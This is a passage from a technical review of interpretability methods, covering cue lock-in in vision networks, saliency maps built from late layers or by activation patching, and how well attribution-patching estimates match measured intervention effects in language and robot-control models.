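Wang and Lu call a lasting loss of withdrawability "lock-in". It starts at the first layer from which withdrawability stays at or below 0.20 for at least three consecutive depths. The table gives the median depth at which lock-in starts, as a fraction of the network's depth, with the interquartile range across pairs in brackets.

| Dataset | Network | Pairs with lock-in | Lock-in depth | Locality fell first |
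|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 0.61 (0.54–0.69) | 84.7% |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 93.1% | 0.57 (0.50–0.65) | 88.5% |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 0.66 (0.57–0.75) | 79.6% |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 89.4% | 0.62 (0.54–0.71) | 82.9% |

In most pairs, replacing the activations at the cue's location a little past the middle of the network removed at most a fifth of the cue's effect. This result is surprisingly strong for Waterbirds, where the cue is the background and usually covers most of the picture. By that depth, the positions over the bird must have carried much of the background's influence, or enough of it to make the rest redundant.

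The order of events is weaker evidence than it appears from the last column. Wang and Lu count locality as having fallen once it stays at or below half its initial value for two consecutive depths, but withdrawability has to fall to 0.20. If both measures started at 1 and declined at the same rate, locality would cross its threshold first.

Some loss of withdrawability is also inevitable in the transformer. ViT-B/16 has an extra class token that collects information from the patches, and the classifier normally uses only this token. Wang and Lu never replace it, so replacing patch tokens at the last layer cannot change the output, wherever the cue's information is. ResNet-50 has no class token and averages over all positions at the end, so its results are better evidence that the cue's influence spread across the image.

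Controls support the link to the cue's location. Replacing random areas of the same size did not reproduce the pattern, and replacing neighbouring areas had an intermediate effect. Enlarging the replaced area delayed lock-in but did not eliminate it, so the depth at which lock-in occurs depends partly on the size of the area chosen.

The result also depends on the second image. For a bird over water, the main test substitutes a land background, which may count as evidence for the rival class. The measured effect then combines removing one cue with adding another. Wang and Lu repeated the test with backgrounds chosen regardless of the bird's class. For the 2,312 pairs that showed lock-in both times, the lock-in depths from the two tests had a rank correlation of 0.79 and differed by a median of 11% of the network's depth. Images that locked in early in one test thus tended to do so in the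 other, but the exact layer was not very stable.

Wang and Lu's proposed repair, Evidence Reset, leaves the classifier unchanged and trains two small networks. One chooses a layer before lock-in, and the other fills in cue-free activations at that layer based on the surrounding ones. Averaged over both classifiers, Evidence Reset raised accuracy in the worst-performing group of images from 75.8% to 93.8% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 77.3% on UrbanCars.

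The repair worked best before lock-in for 83% to 91% of the pairs with lock-in, and Wang and Lu take this as independent evidence for the boundary. But they trained the filling-in network on each image only at a layer before lock-in, so it would probably have done worse at later layers anyway.

### What this implies for maps from late layers

Grad-CAM and similar methods compute scores in a late layer and upsample them to the size of the image. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) extends class activation maps to transformers, assuming that each patch token still corresponds to its region of the image. If evidence spreads as Wang and Lu describe, activations at a location may no longer represent the evidence that entered there. This is an inference, because Wang and Lu did not compute any saliency maps, but they do remark that a map may keep highlighting a cue after its location has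 stopped controlling the prediction.

In the two-position network, multiplying each late activation by its derivative gives (0, 5). This describes the late layer exactly, since the output equals the right-hand activation. But stretching these values over the picture gives the right half all the credit, although 4 of the 5 points entered on the left. The same calculation at the input gives (4, 1).

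The activations over the heron could therefore contain evidence from the water. A late-layer map would then outline the bird even though the network had relied on the background. The map would be faithful to the late layer but misleading about which part of the photograph the network used, and it would look more convincing than an accurate map.

*SAP-ViT* (2026) warns against this reading in medical images. It scores the patch tokens of a transformer's last layer, but allows for an influential token representing more than its own patch. A second network estimates what context the token contains and searches for input patches that resemble it. The resemblance can suggest where the evidence came from, but it does not prove that those patches had an influence.

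### Information that is present but unused, and the reverse

A vision transformer trained to count objects provides more direct evidence that activations can carry information from elsewhere. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained the 12-layer network to count black squares and rectangles on an empty background. Each image contained one to ten objects, and the network reached 100% accuracy on both training and test images.

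In the main example, one image contains objects A and B, and the other contains only A. Huang and Chang copied activations between the two runs, one layer at a time and in both directions:

- Copying the activations at B's location changed the count from 1 to 2, or from 2 to 1, only in the early layers.
- Copying the activations at A's location had the same effect in the middle layers.
- Copying the class token had this effect only in the final layers.

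The result for A is the surprising one, because A looks the same in both images. Its middle-layer activations must have differed because of B, so a viewer who took them to represent only A would misread them. This is the same concern that applies to late-layer maps.

Huang and Chang also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the total count from a single token's activations. In the middle layers, the probes predicted the count poorly from tokens over objects, although copying those tokens could change the answer. In the final layers, their accuracy on these tokens was over 90%, but copying the tokens no longer had any effect. Probes on the class token reached about 90% accuracy in the middle layers, well before copying it affected the answer.

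An activation can therefore contain information that the model doesn't use, and it can affect the output even if a probe finds little in it. A saliency map that depends only on what the activations contain, such as EigenCAM's, could highlight the object tokens in the final layers even if the model doesn't use them.

The mismatch arises partly because the probe had to choose among ten counts, while the copied activation only had to change the answer by one. Huang and Chang's larger examples fit this explanation. When they copied the rectangle's activations from an image of three objects into one that showed the rectangle alone, the count rose from 1 to 2 but never to 3. A linear probe can also miss information that the network extracts nonlinearly. Copying the class token in the middle layers may fail even if its content is relevant, because later layers keep adding to it.

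Huang and Chang checked 20 pairs of images on one trained network. This shows that one of the two properties can hold without the other, but not how often that happens in networks trained on photographs.

### Making a saliency map by patching

Activation patching can also produce a saliency map. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, describe a method called CAAP, which inserts parts of a photograph's internal activations into the run for a blank white image:

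1. Run a vision transformer on the photograph and on the blank image, and store the activations.
2. Choose a patch. In the blank run, replace the activations of that patch and its eight neighbours with those from the photograph, from the first layer to about two thirds of the way through.
3. Recompute the class token, which now draws on nine tokens from the photograph and blank tokens everywhere else.
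4. Use the resulting class score as the patch's saliency, and repeat for every patch.

With a separate class token for each patch, a single further pass computes all the scores at once without any approximation.

This tests whether each small area is sufficient on its own, so it can credit each of several patches that contain the same evidence. The inserted activations also include context from the photograph, which a patch of pixels pasted onto a blank image lacks. Inserting a single token was usually not enough, and using the 3 × 3 neighbourhood improved the results.

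Izadi and colleagues used insertion and deletion scores to compare the maps on 500 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the insertion score minus the deletion score, in percentage points, for four large transformers; higher is better. RISE is the random-mask method, and Libra IxG+ is a corrected form of gradient times input. The two rows on single areas give the class score after a 3 × 3 group of patches is pasted onto a blank image or removed from the photograph.

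| Method | ViT-L | CLIP-L | DINOv2-L | DeiT3-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 16.3 | 23.3 | 18.4 | 12.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 21.4 | 26.5 | 26.7 | 30.4 |
| Libra IxG+ | 19.2 | 31.0 | 14.2 | 35.8 |
| Single areas removed | 10.9 | 12.0 | 20.4 | 18.8 |
| Single areas pasted | 13.9 | 31.5 | 29.6 | 31.2 |
| CAAP | 30.8 | 41.5 | 37.0 | 33.3 |

CAAP had the best result on three of the four networks, but Libra IxG+ did better on DeiT3-L. The fairest comparison for CAAP is with pasting pixels, because the two methods differ mainly in whether they insert pixels or activations. The paper reports much smaller differences for pasting (10.6, 14.9, 19.6 and 22.2), but these do not match its own insertion and deletion scores, so the table uses the differences between those scores. By these values, CAAP leads pasting by 17 points on ViT-L but only 2 on DeiT3-L. On CLIP-L and DINOv2-L, pasting pixels did at least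 as well as the three established methods, so only part of CAAP's lead over them comes from using activations.

On four convolutional networks, CAAP outperformed removing single areas from the photograph by only 0.2 to 2.2 points, with an uncertainty of about one point on each score. Izadi and colleagues suggest that transformers cope better with unusual inputs and activations, which agrees with the earlier finding that they handle missing patches better.

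The insertion and deletion scores have the usual weaknesses of pixel tests. CAAP also resembles the insertion test, since both add parts of a photograph to an image that lacks clear evidence. This resemblance does not explain CAAP's results, because most of its lead came from the deletion scores.

Izadi and colleagues stop copying at two thirds of the depth because, in later layers, tokens over an object attend more to the background. When they varied the cut-off, scores were best at intermediate depths and got worse when they also copied the late layers. This indirectly supports the concern about late-layer maps.

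CAAP's cut-off may still be rather late. In a 12-block transformer, CAAP copies activations up to the eighth block, whereas Wang and Lu found a median lock-in around the seventh. The depths are not strictly comparable because the two experiments used different images and interventions. But some of the copied activations may already contain evidence from other parts of the photograph, which CAAP would attribute to the wrong patch.

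Its altered run is also artificial because the blank tokens keep their stored values whatever tokens are inserted, which would not happen with any image. Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that the activations are off-distribution but found no harm to performance. Changing the blank image from white to black, grey or noise made little difference to the scores, which is reassuring given how sensitive deletion tests are to the fill.

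### What patching can and cannot establish

Patching explains the difference between two runs, whereas a saliency map is supposed to explain a prediction. If both versions of the heron photograph contain the same reeds, the activations over the reeds will be nearly identical, so replacing them will barely change the prediction, even if the network relies on them heavily. A map that highlights the reeds could be right even though patching finds no effect. Checking that map requires a second image that differs where the reeds are.

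Copying activations in both directions can help detect redundant evidence. Suppose either the beak or the legs would be enough to identify the heron, and the second image has neither. Replacing the beak activations in the original run doesn't change the score, because the legs are still represented, but copying the original beak activations into the second run restores the score. Together, these results suggest that the evidence was redundant, though neither is enough to show it alone.

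An experimenter could also test a saliency map directly by patching an early or middle layer and recomputing Grad-CAM at a later one. Realistic replacement values make a change in the map easier to interpret than zeros do. Realistic values don't help with a plain gradient map, because the derivative through a copied activation is zero, as it is with any constant.

The main practical obstacles are obtaining a suitable second image and doing enough computation. A doctor has no version of a patient's scan that is identical except for the tumour, so a program would have to generate one, and it might change other parts of the scan too. Testing units one by one requires a separate partial run of the model for each unit, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead.

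## Comparing gradient scores with the measured effect of erasing components

Gradient times input can score any activation inside a network, as well as the pixels of a photograph. Scores for internal components (units, channels or whole layers) are easier to check, because an experimenter can erase the component and measure how much the output changes. Most comparisons between gradient scores and measured effects come from language models, where researchers use the scores to avoid running millions of separate erasures.

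### Attribution patching

Suppose an experimenter replaces an activation a with a value r. The exact effect is y(r) − y(a), where y is the output. Close to a, the output changes at the rate ∂y/∂a. Assuming that this rate holds all the way to r gives

y(r) − y(a) ≈ (r − a) × ∂y/∂a

In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposed estimating the effect of activation patching as (r − a) × ∂y/∂a, where a is the original activation, r is its replacement from the network's run on a second input, and y is the output. Setting r to zero gives −a × ∂y/∂a, which is gradient times activation with the sign reversed. A positive gradient-times-activation score therefore predicts that erasing the activation will lower the output.

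The version that estimates the effect of setting an activation to zero, by multiplying the activation by its gradient, is older. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) used it to decide which feature maps to remove from an image classifier, and *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) gives the same derivation. HiResCAM builds its map from the same products.

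In the earlier example, the output is y = 2h₁ + h₂ − 4h₃ and the hidden units are (1, 1, 0). Erasing h₂ has an estimated effect of −1 × 1 = −1, and replacing h₃ with 0.5 has an estimated effect of 0.5 × (−4) = −2. Both estimates are exact because the output layer is linear. The estimate is much worse at the input, where setting x₂ to 0 has an estimated effect of −1 but an actual effect of −3. The error arises because h₃ was inactive on the original input and so contributed nothing to the gradient.

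Attribution patching takes much less computation than activation patching. Activation patching needs one forward pass per component, while attribution patching needs two forward passes, one for each input, and a single backward pass that covers all components. The language model GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads (attention calculations that run in parallel within a layer), so using activation patching to test each head at each position in a 100-token text would take 120,000 forward passes. Nanda estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster.

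Nanda recommends using the method to find candidates to test with exact interventions. He found the estimate decent for small activations, such as the output of one attention head, and bad for large ones, such as the residual stream (the running total to which every transformer layer adds its output).

### Weak agreement but good circuit recovery

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate (attribution patching) to edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches another. Earlier researchers had identified a circuit, the set of edges responsible for the model's behaviour, for each of three language tasks. Attribution patching recovered these circuits better than ACDC, an established method based on exact interventions, on two of the three tasks and on average.

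On one of the tasks, the estimates were also compared with the exact effects. They accounted for only 27% of the variation in those effects (R² = 0.27).

These results are compatible because recovering a circuit only requires ranking its edges above the others. For example, if four edges have exact effects of 0, 0, 1 and 3 and estimates of 0, 0, 6 and 2, the R² is 0.11, but the two edges that matter still have the highest estimates. The two comparisons also use different standards, since one uses exact effects and the other uses circuits that people identified by hand. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that those circuits may contain mistakes.

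Scatter alone flattens a line of best fit, so the slope of 0.53 doesn't support Syed and colleagues' inference that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. Together, the slope and the R² imply that the estimates and the exact effects had almost the same spread. The evidence of overestimation is better for a few outlying edges. When the researchers moved the activations on these edges gradually towards their replacement values, the output changed quickly at first and then more slowly, so the initial gradient exaggerated the total change.

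The gradient estimate fails completely if the experimenter uses a smooth measure of how far the altered output is from the original, such as the KL divergence. Before anything is erased, this measure is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and every component gets a score of zero.

### Saturated attention

An underestimate can be worse than an overestimate, because nobody will test a component that appears not to matter. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two main causes of such false negatives in language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

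Saturation can make a gradient score much smaller than the measured effect of erasing a component. If only one token's key changes, that token's attention weight is w = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is its score relative to the other tokens. This curve is steep near s = 0 and nearly flat at both ends. At s = 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is only 0.0025. If replacing the key lowers s to 0, the weight falls to 0.5, a change of −0.498. The gradient estimate is the change in s times the slope, or −6 × 0.0025 = −0.015, about a thirtieth of the true change. Gradient maps of the input have the same problem where the output has levelled off.

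Weights close to zero are on the other flat part of the curve. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small weight w becomes large only after its score rises by about log(1/w), which is roughly 7 when w is 0.001.

Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly with the replaced query or key and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example, the estimate then starts from the correct change of −0.498. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. On a question about which country a city is in, this correction accounted for most of the reduction in false negatives among attention components.

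### Cancelling effects

The second cause is cancellation. Suppose erasing a component directly lowers the output by 10, but a later layer responds to the erasure and raises it by 9. The true total effect is −1. If the gradient estimates the direct effect correctly but overestimates the later layer's response by 10%, at 9.9, the estimated total is −0.1, an error of 90%.

To catch such cases, Kramár and colleagues compute one estimate per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and combine the absolute values. Blocking the layer that reacts leaves the direct effect of −10. In a network with 11 layers, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the nine remaining layers gives 0.1. Their formula divides the sum of the absolute values by 10, so the score is (10 + 0.9)/10 = 1.09. This is close to the effect's true size of 1 only by coincidence, but it is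 large enough to get the component tested. The method needs one backward pass per layer.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. For the three worst false negatives that the method corrected among single neurons, the direct effect was 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times the total effect. The first two neurons fit the explanation. The third had no direct effect to cancel, though several indirect effects may have cancelled each other.

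Attribution patching beat all the other fast methods tested, and the corrected version did better than the original. But the comparison measured how quickly an experimenter could find the most important components, confirming each one with an exact intervention. It did not measure how closely the estimates matched the size of the exact effects, and it counted false positives only as wasted effort. People read saliency maps without that confirmation, so a false positive in a map does as much harm as a false negative.

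### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method originally developed for maps of the input. The estimate is still (r − a) times a number from a single backward pass, but that pass treats some nonlinear parts of the network as constants.

The activation function GELU shows why relevance patching can help. GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU that multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1, GELU(x) = x × Φ(x). At x = −1, the factor is 0.159, the output is −0.159 and the slope is −0.083. Setting x to 0 raises the output by 0.159, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.083, which has the wrong sign. Relevance patching keeps the factor fixed and predicts a rise of 1 × 0.159, which is exact. For a single GELU unit, this prediction is always exact when the replacement value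 is zero, but not for other values.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both estimates on 100 pairs of prompts in which a model must identify which of two people received something. The table gives each estimate's correlation with the exact effects for four of the eight models, first for the gradient and then for relevance patching. MLP blocks are the parts of a transformer that process each token separately.

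| Model | Attention outputs | MLP outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979, 0.962 | 0.195, 0.992 | 0.753, 0.968 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.461, 0.965 | 0.006, 0.956 | 0.740, 0.853 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.942, 0.956 | 0.910, 0.952 | 0.391, 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395, 0.569 | 0.471, 0.622 | 0.230, 0.549 |

Relevance patching did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons, with the same amount of computation. It was still mediocre on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. Correlation is also unaffected by scale, so the estimates could all be too large by the same factor.

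LRP's strong results here are a little surprising, since some versions of it nearly reproduce the input in a random network, and one version assigned relevance to disconnected parts of an image. But Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used a different rule for the linear layers, equivalent to gradient times input, so their results don't show that those versions are reliable.

### Correcting for curvature

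In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) analyse the error itself. If δ = r − a is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, then

error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The first term measures how much the output curves in the direction of the change. Adding it to the estimate removes the largest part of the error if the change is small. Dividing the term's size by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score, and values above about 0.3 are treated as a warning.

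For the saturated attention weight, the first term is −0.044, three times the original estimate, so the reliability score correctly gives a warning. The corrected estimate, −0.059, is still far from −0.498. A multi-step version splits the change into equal parts and applies the correction at each one. With five steps, it gives −0.488.

Their main measure is the average error for the five attention heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. In the table, "names" is a task like the one above, and "facts" tests factual recall. The results in the last column use the gradient averaged over ten points between the old and new activations.

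| Model and task | Uncorrected | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

The correction worked well on some tasks, but on Pythia-410M a single step doubled the error. None of the methods helped much on factual recall. Integrated gradients would reach the exact effect with enough points, so an error of 41% after ten points suggests that the output changes very unevenly along the path.

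Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the layers after the component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04). They conclude that local repairs such as Kramár and colleagues' cannot be enough. But their comparison left out that method, which recomputes the attention weights exactly instead of estimating their curvature. The two diagnoses could both be right, because the papers looked at different components. Kramár and colleagues looked at queries and keys, which feed straight into the attention weights, where saturation occurs, while Zhang and Wang tested the outputs of heads and MLP neurons.

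A bigger problem is that the correction seems to take more compute than measuring a head's exact effect, which requires one forward pass. According to the paper, the correction takes two backward passes per head, and Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass. The analysis is therefore more useful for explaining the errors than for fixing them.

Other remedies need less computation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) and *Beyond Patching* (2026) describe one that averages each component's gradient as the whole first input changes gradually into the second. This takes only a few passes in total, but all the components change together, whereas activation patching changes one and lets the rest respond.

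Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measure a small sample of components exactly and shift the other estimates by the sample's median error. This works because many errors on the same prompt have the same sign. It reduced the average error by 11% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure the highest-ranked components. Reusing errors from earlier prompts cut the error in average effects by at least 75% on factual recall but raised it by 52% for one model on the names task.

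### Two robot-control models

The most striking disagreement comes from models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) changed the instructions, for example from "left" to "right", and patched the layers that generate the movements. The correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.946 for the model GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 for π0.5, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

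The gradient estimates for π0.5 were worst where they had the wrong sign. In four layers, the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the measured effects were between −0.05 and −0.35, so the estimates were also far too small in magnitude. Excluding the sign errors raised the correlation between estimated and measured effects only to 0.097, so they were not the only problem.

Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects build up over the later layers, and that changes of direction may push the model past a threshold. They did not test either idea. Nanda had warned that the estimate is poor for large activations. Wulff and Cangelosi patched large activations in both models, so size alone does not explain the difference.

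### Why model-dependence is not enough

Every estimate for π0.5 was computed from the model's own weights and activations, so scrambling the weights would almost certainly change the estimates, and they would pass a randomization test. Yet they barely predicted the effect of replacing a layer's activations. The same is true of the gradient scores for the MLP blocks of GPT-2 large, which had a correlation of 0.006 with the measured effects.

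A saliency map that changes with the weights contains some information about the network, but it may not be the information the reader wants. The gradient correctly describes how the output responds to tiny changes. Someone who uses the map to judge which components the network relied on needs to know the effect of a large change, such as erasing a component. That effect can differ from the gradient's estimate in size and even in sign.

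### Whether the exact intervention deserves to be the standard

All these comparisons treat the result of the exact intervention as the truth, but that result depends on the replacement value, as the two replacements for h₃ in the worked example showed. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found many variants of activation patching in use and little consensus on how to choose the second input or measure the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, also warn of pitfalls in choosing a measure.

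The correlations above still hold, because the estimate and the measurement used the same replacement value. But they are limited evidence about importance in general, since a score that perfectly predicts the effect of one replacement may poorly predict the effect of another.

Sometimes the gradient arguably describes the original run better than the measured effect does. In the earlier network with a backup unit, y = ReLU(h) + ReLU(1 − h). At h = 1, the gradient estimate for erasing h is −1, but the measured effect is 0 because the second term rises from 0 to 1. Judged by the measurement, the estimate is completely wrong, even though ReLU(h) supplied the whole output in the original run. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that exact interventions give too little weight to such components. Computing the gradient also avoids putting the network into a state that no input would produce.

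Erasing a component is still the better way to test a claim about what would happen without it, because it measures that effect directly. If a gradient score disagrees with the measured effect, the experimenter should try other replacement values and freeze the later units that could compensate for the erasure. If the two still disagree, the gradient score is probably wrong.

### From components to pixels

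Gradient times input is attribution patching applied to the pixels, with a black image as the second input. An occlusion map with black patches is the corresponding exact measurement. The two will probably agree less well than estimates and measurements do for most internal components, because a change to the pixels has to pass through every layer, and for π0.5 the estimates were furthest off in the early layers. Rao and colleagues' grid test also supports this, since gradient-based maps did poorly at the input and well at the last convolutional layer.

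Erasing a single pixel is a small change, which helps the gradient estimate its effect accurately. In a network made only of weighted sums and ReLU units, the estimate is exact as long as no unit switches on or off. But people read heatmaps by region, and covering a whole region, such as a bird's beak, switches many units. Adding up the scores of the region's pixels ignores this switching.

Evidence from image networks is scarce. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) reports a very high correlation between gradient-based scores and the exact effect of removing filters from ResNet-18. Those scores measure each filter's importance over many images, so errors on single images may have averaged out. Convolutional networks also lack the attention layers where Kramár and colleagues found saturation. The correlations for language models varied too much to predict the correlation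 for a given image classifier.

For coarse maps, an experimenter can measure the effect of erasing each position directly instead of estimating it from gradients. A Grad-CAM map with 14 × 14 cells has 196 positions, so erasing each one in turn takes 196 forward passes. Erasing each pixel of a 224 × 224 photograph in turn would take about 50,000.
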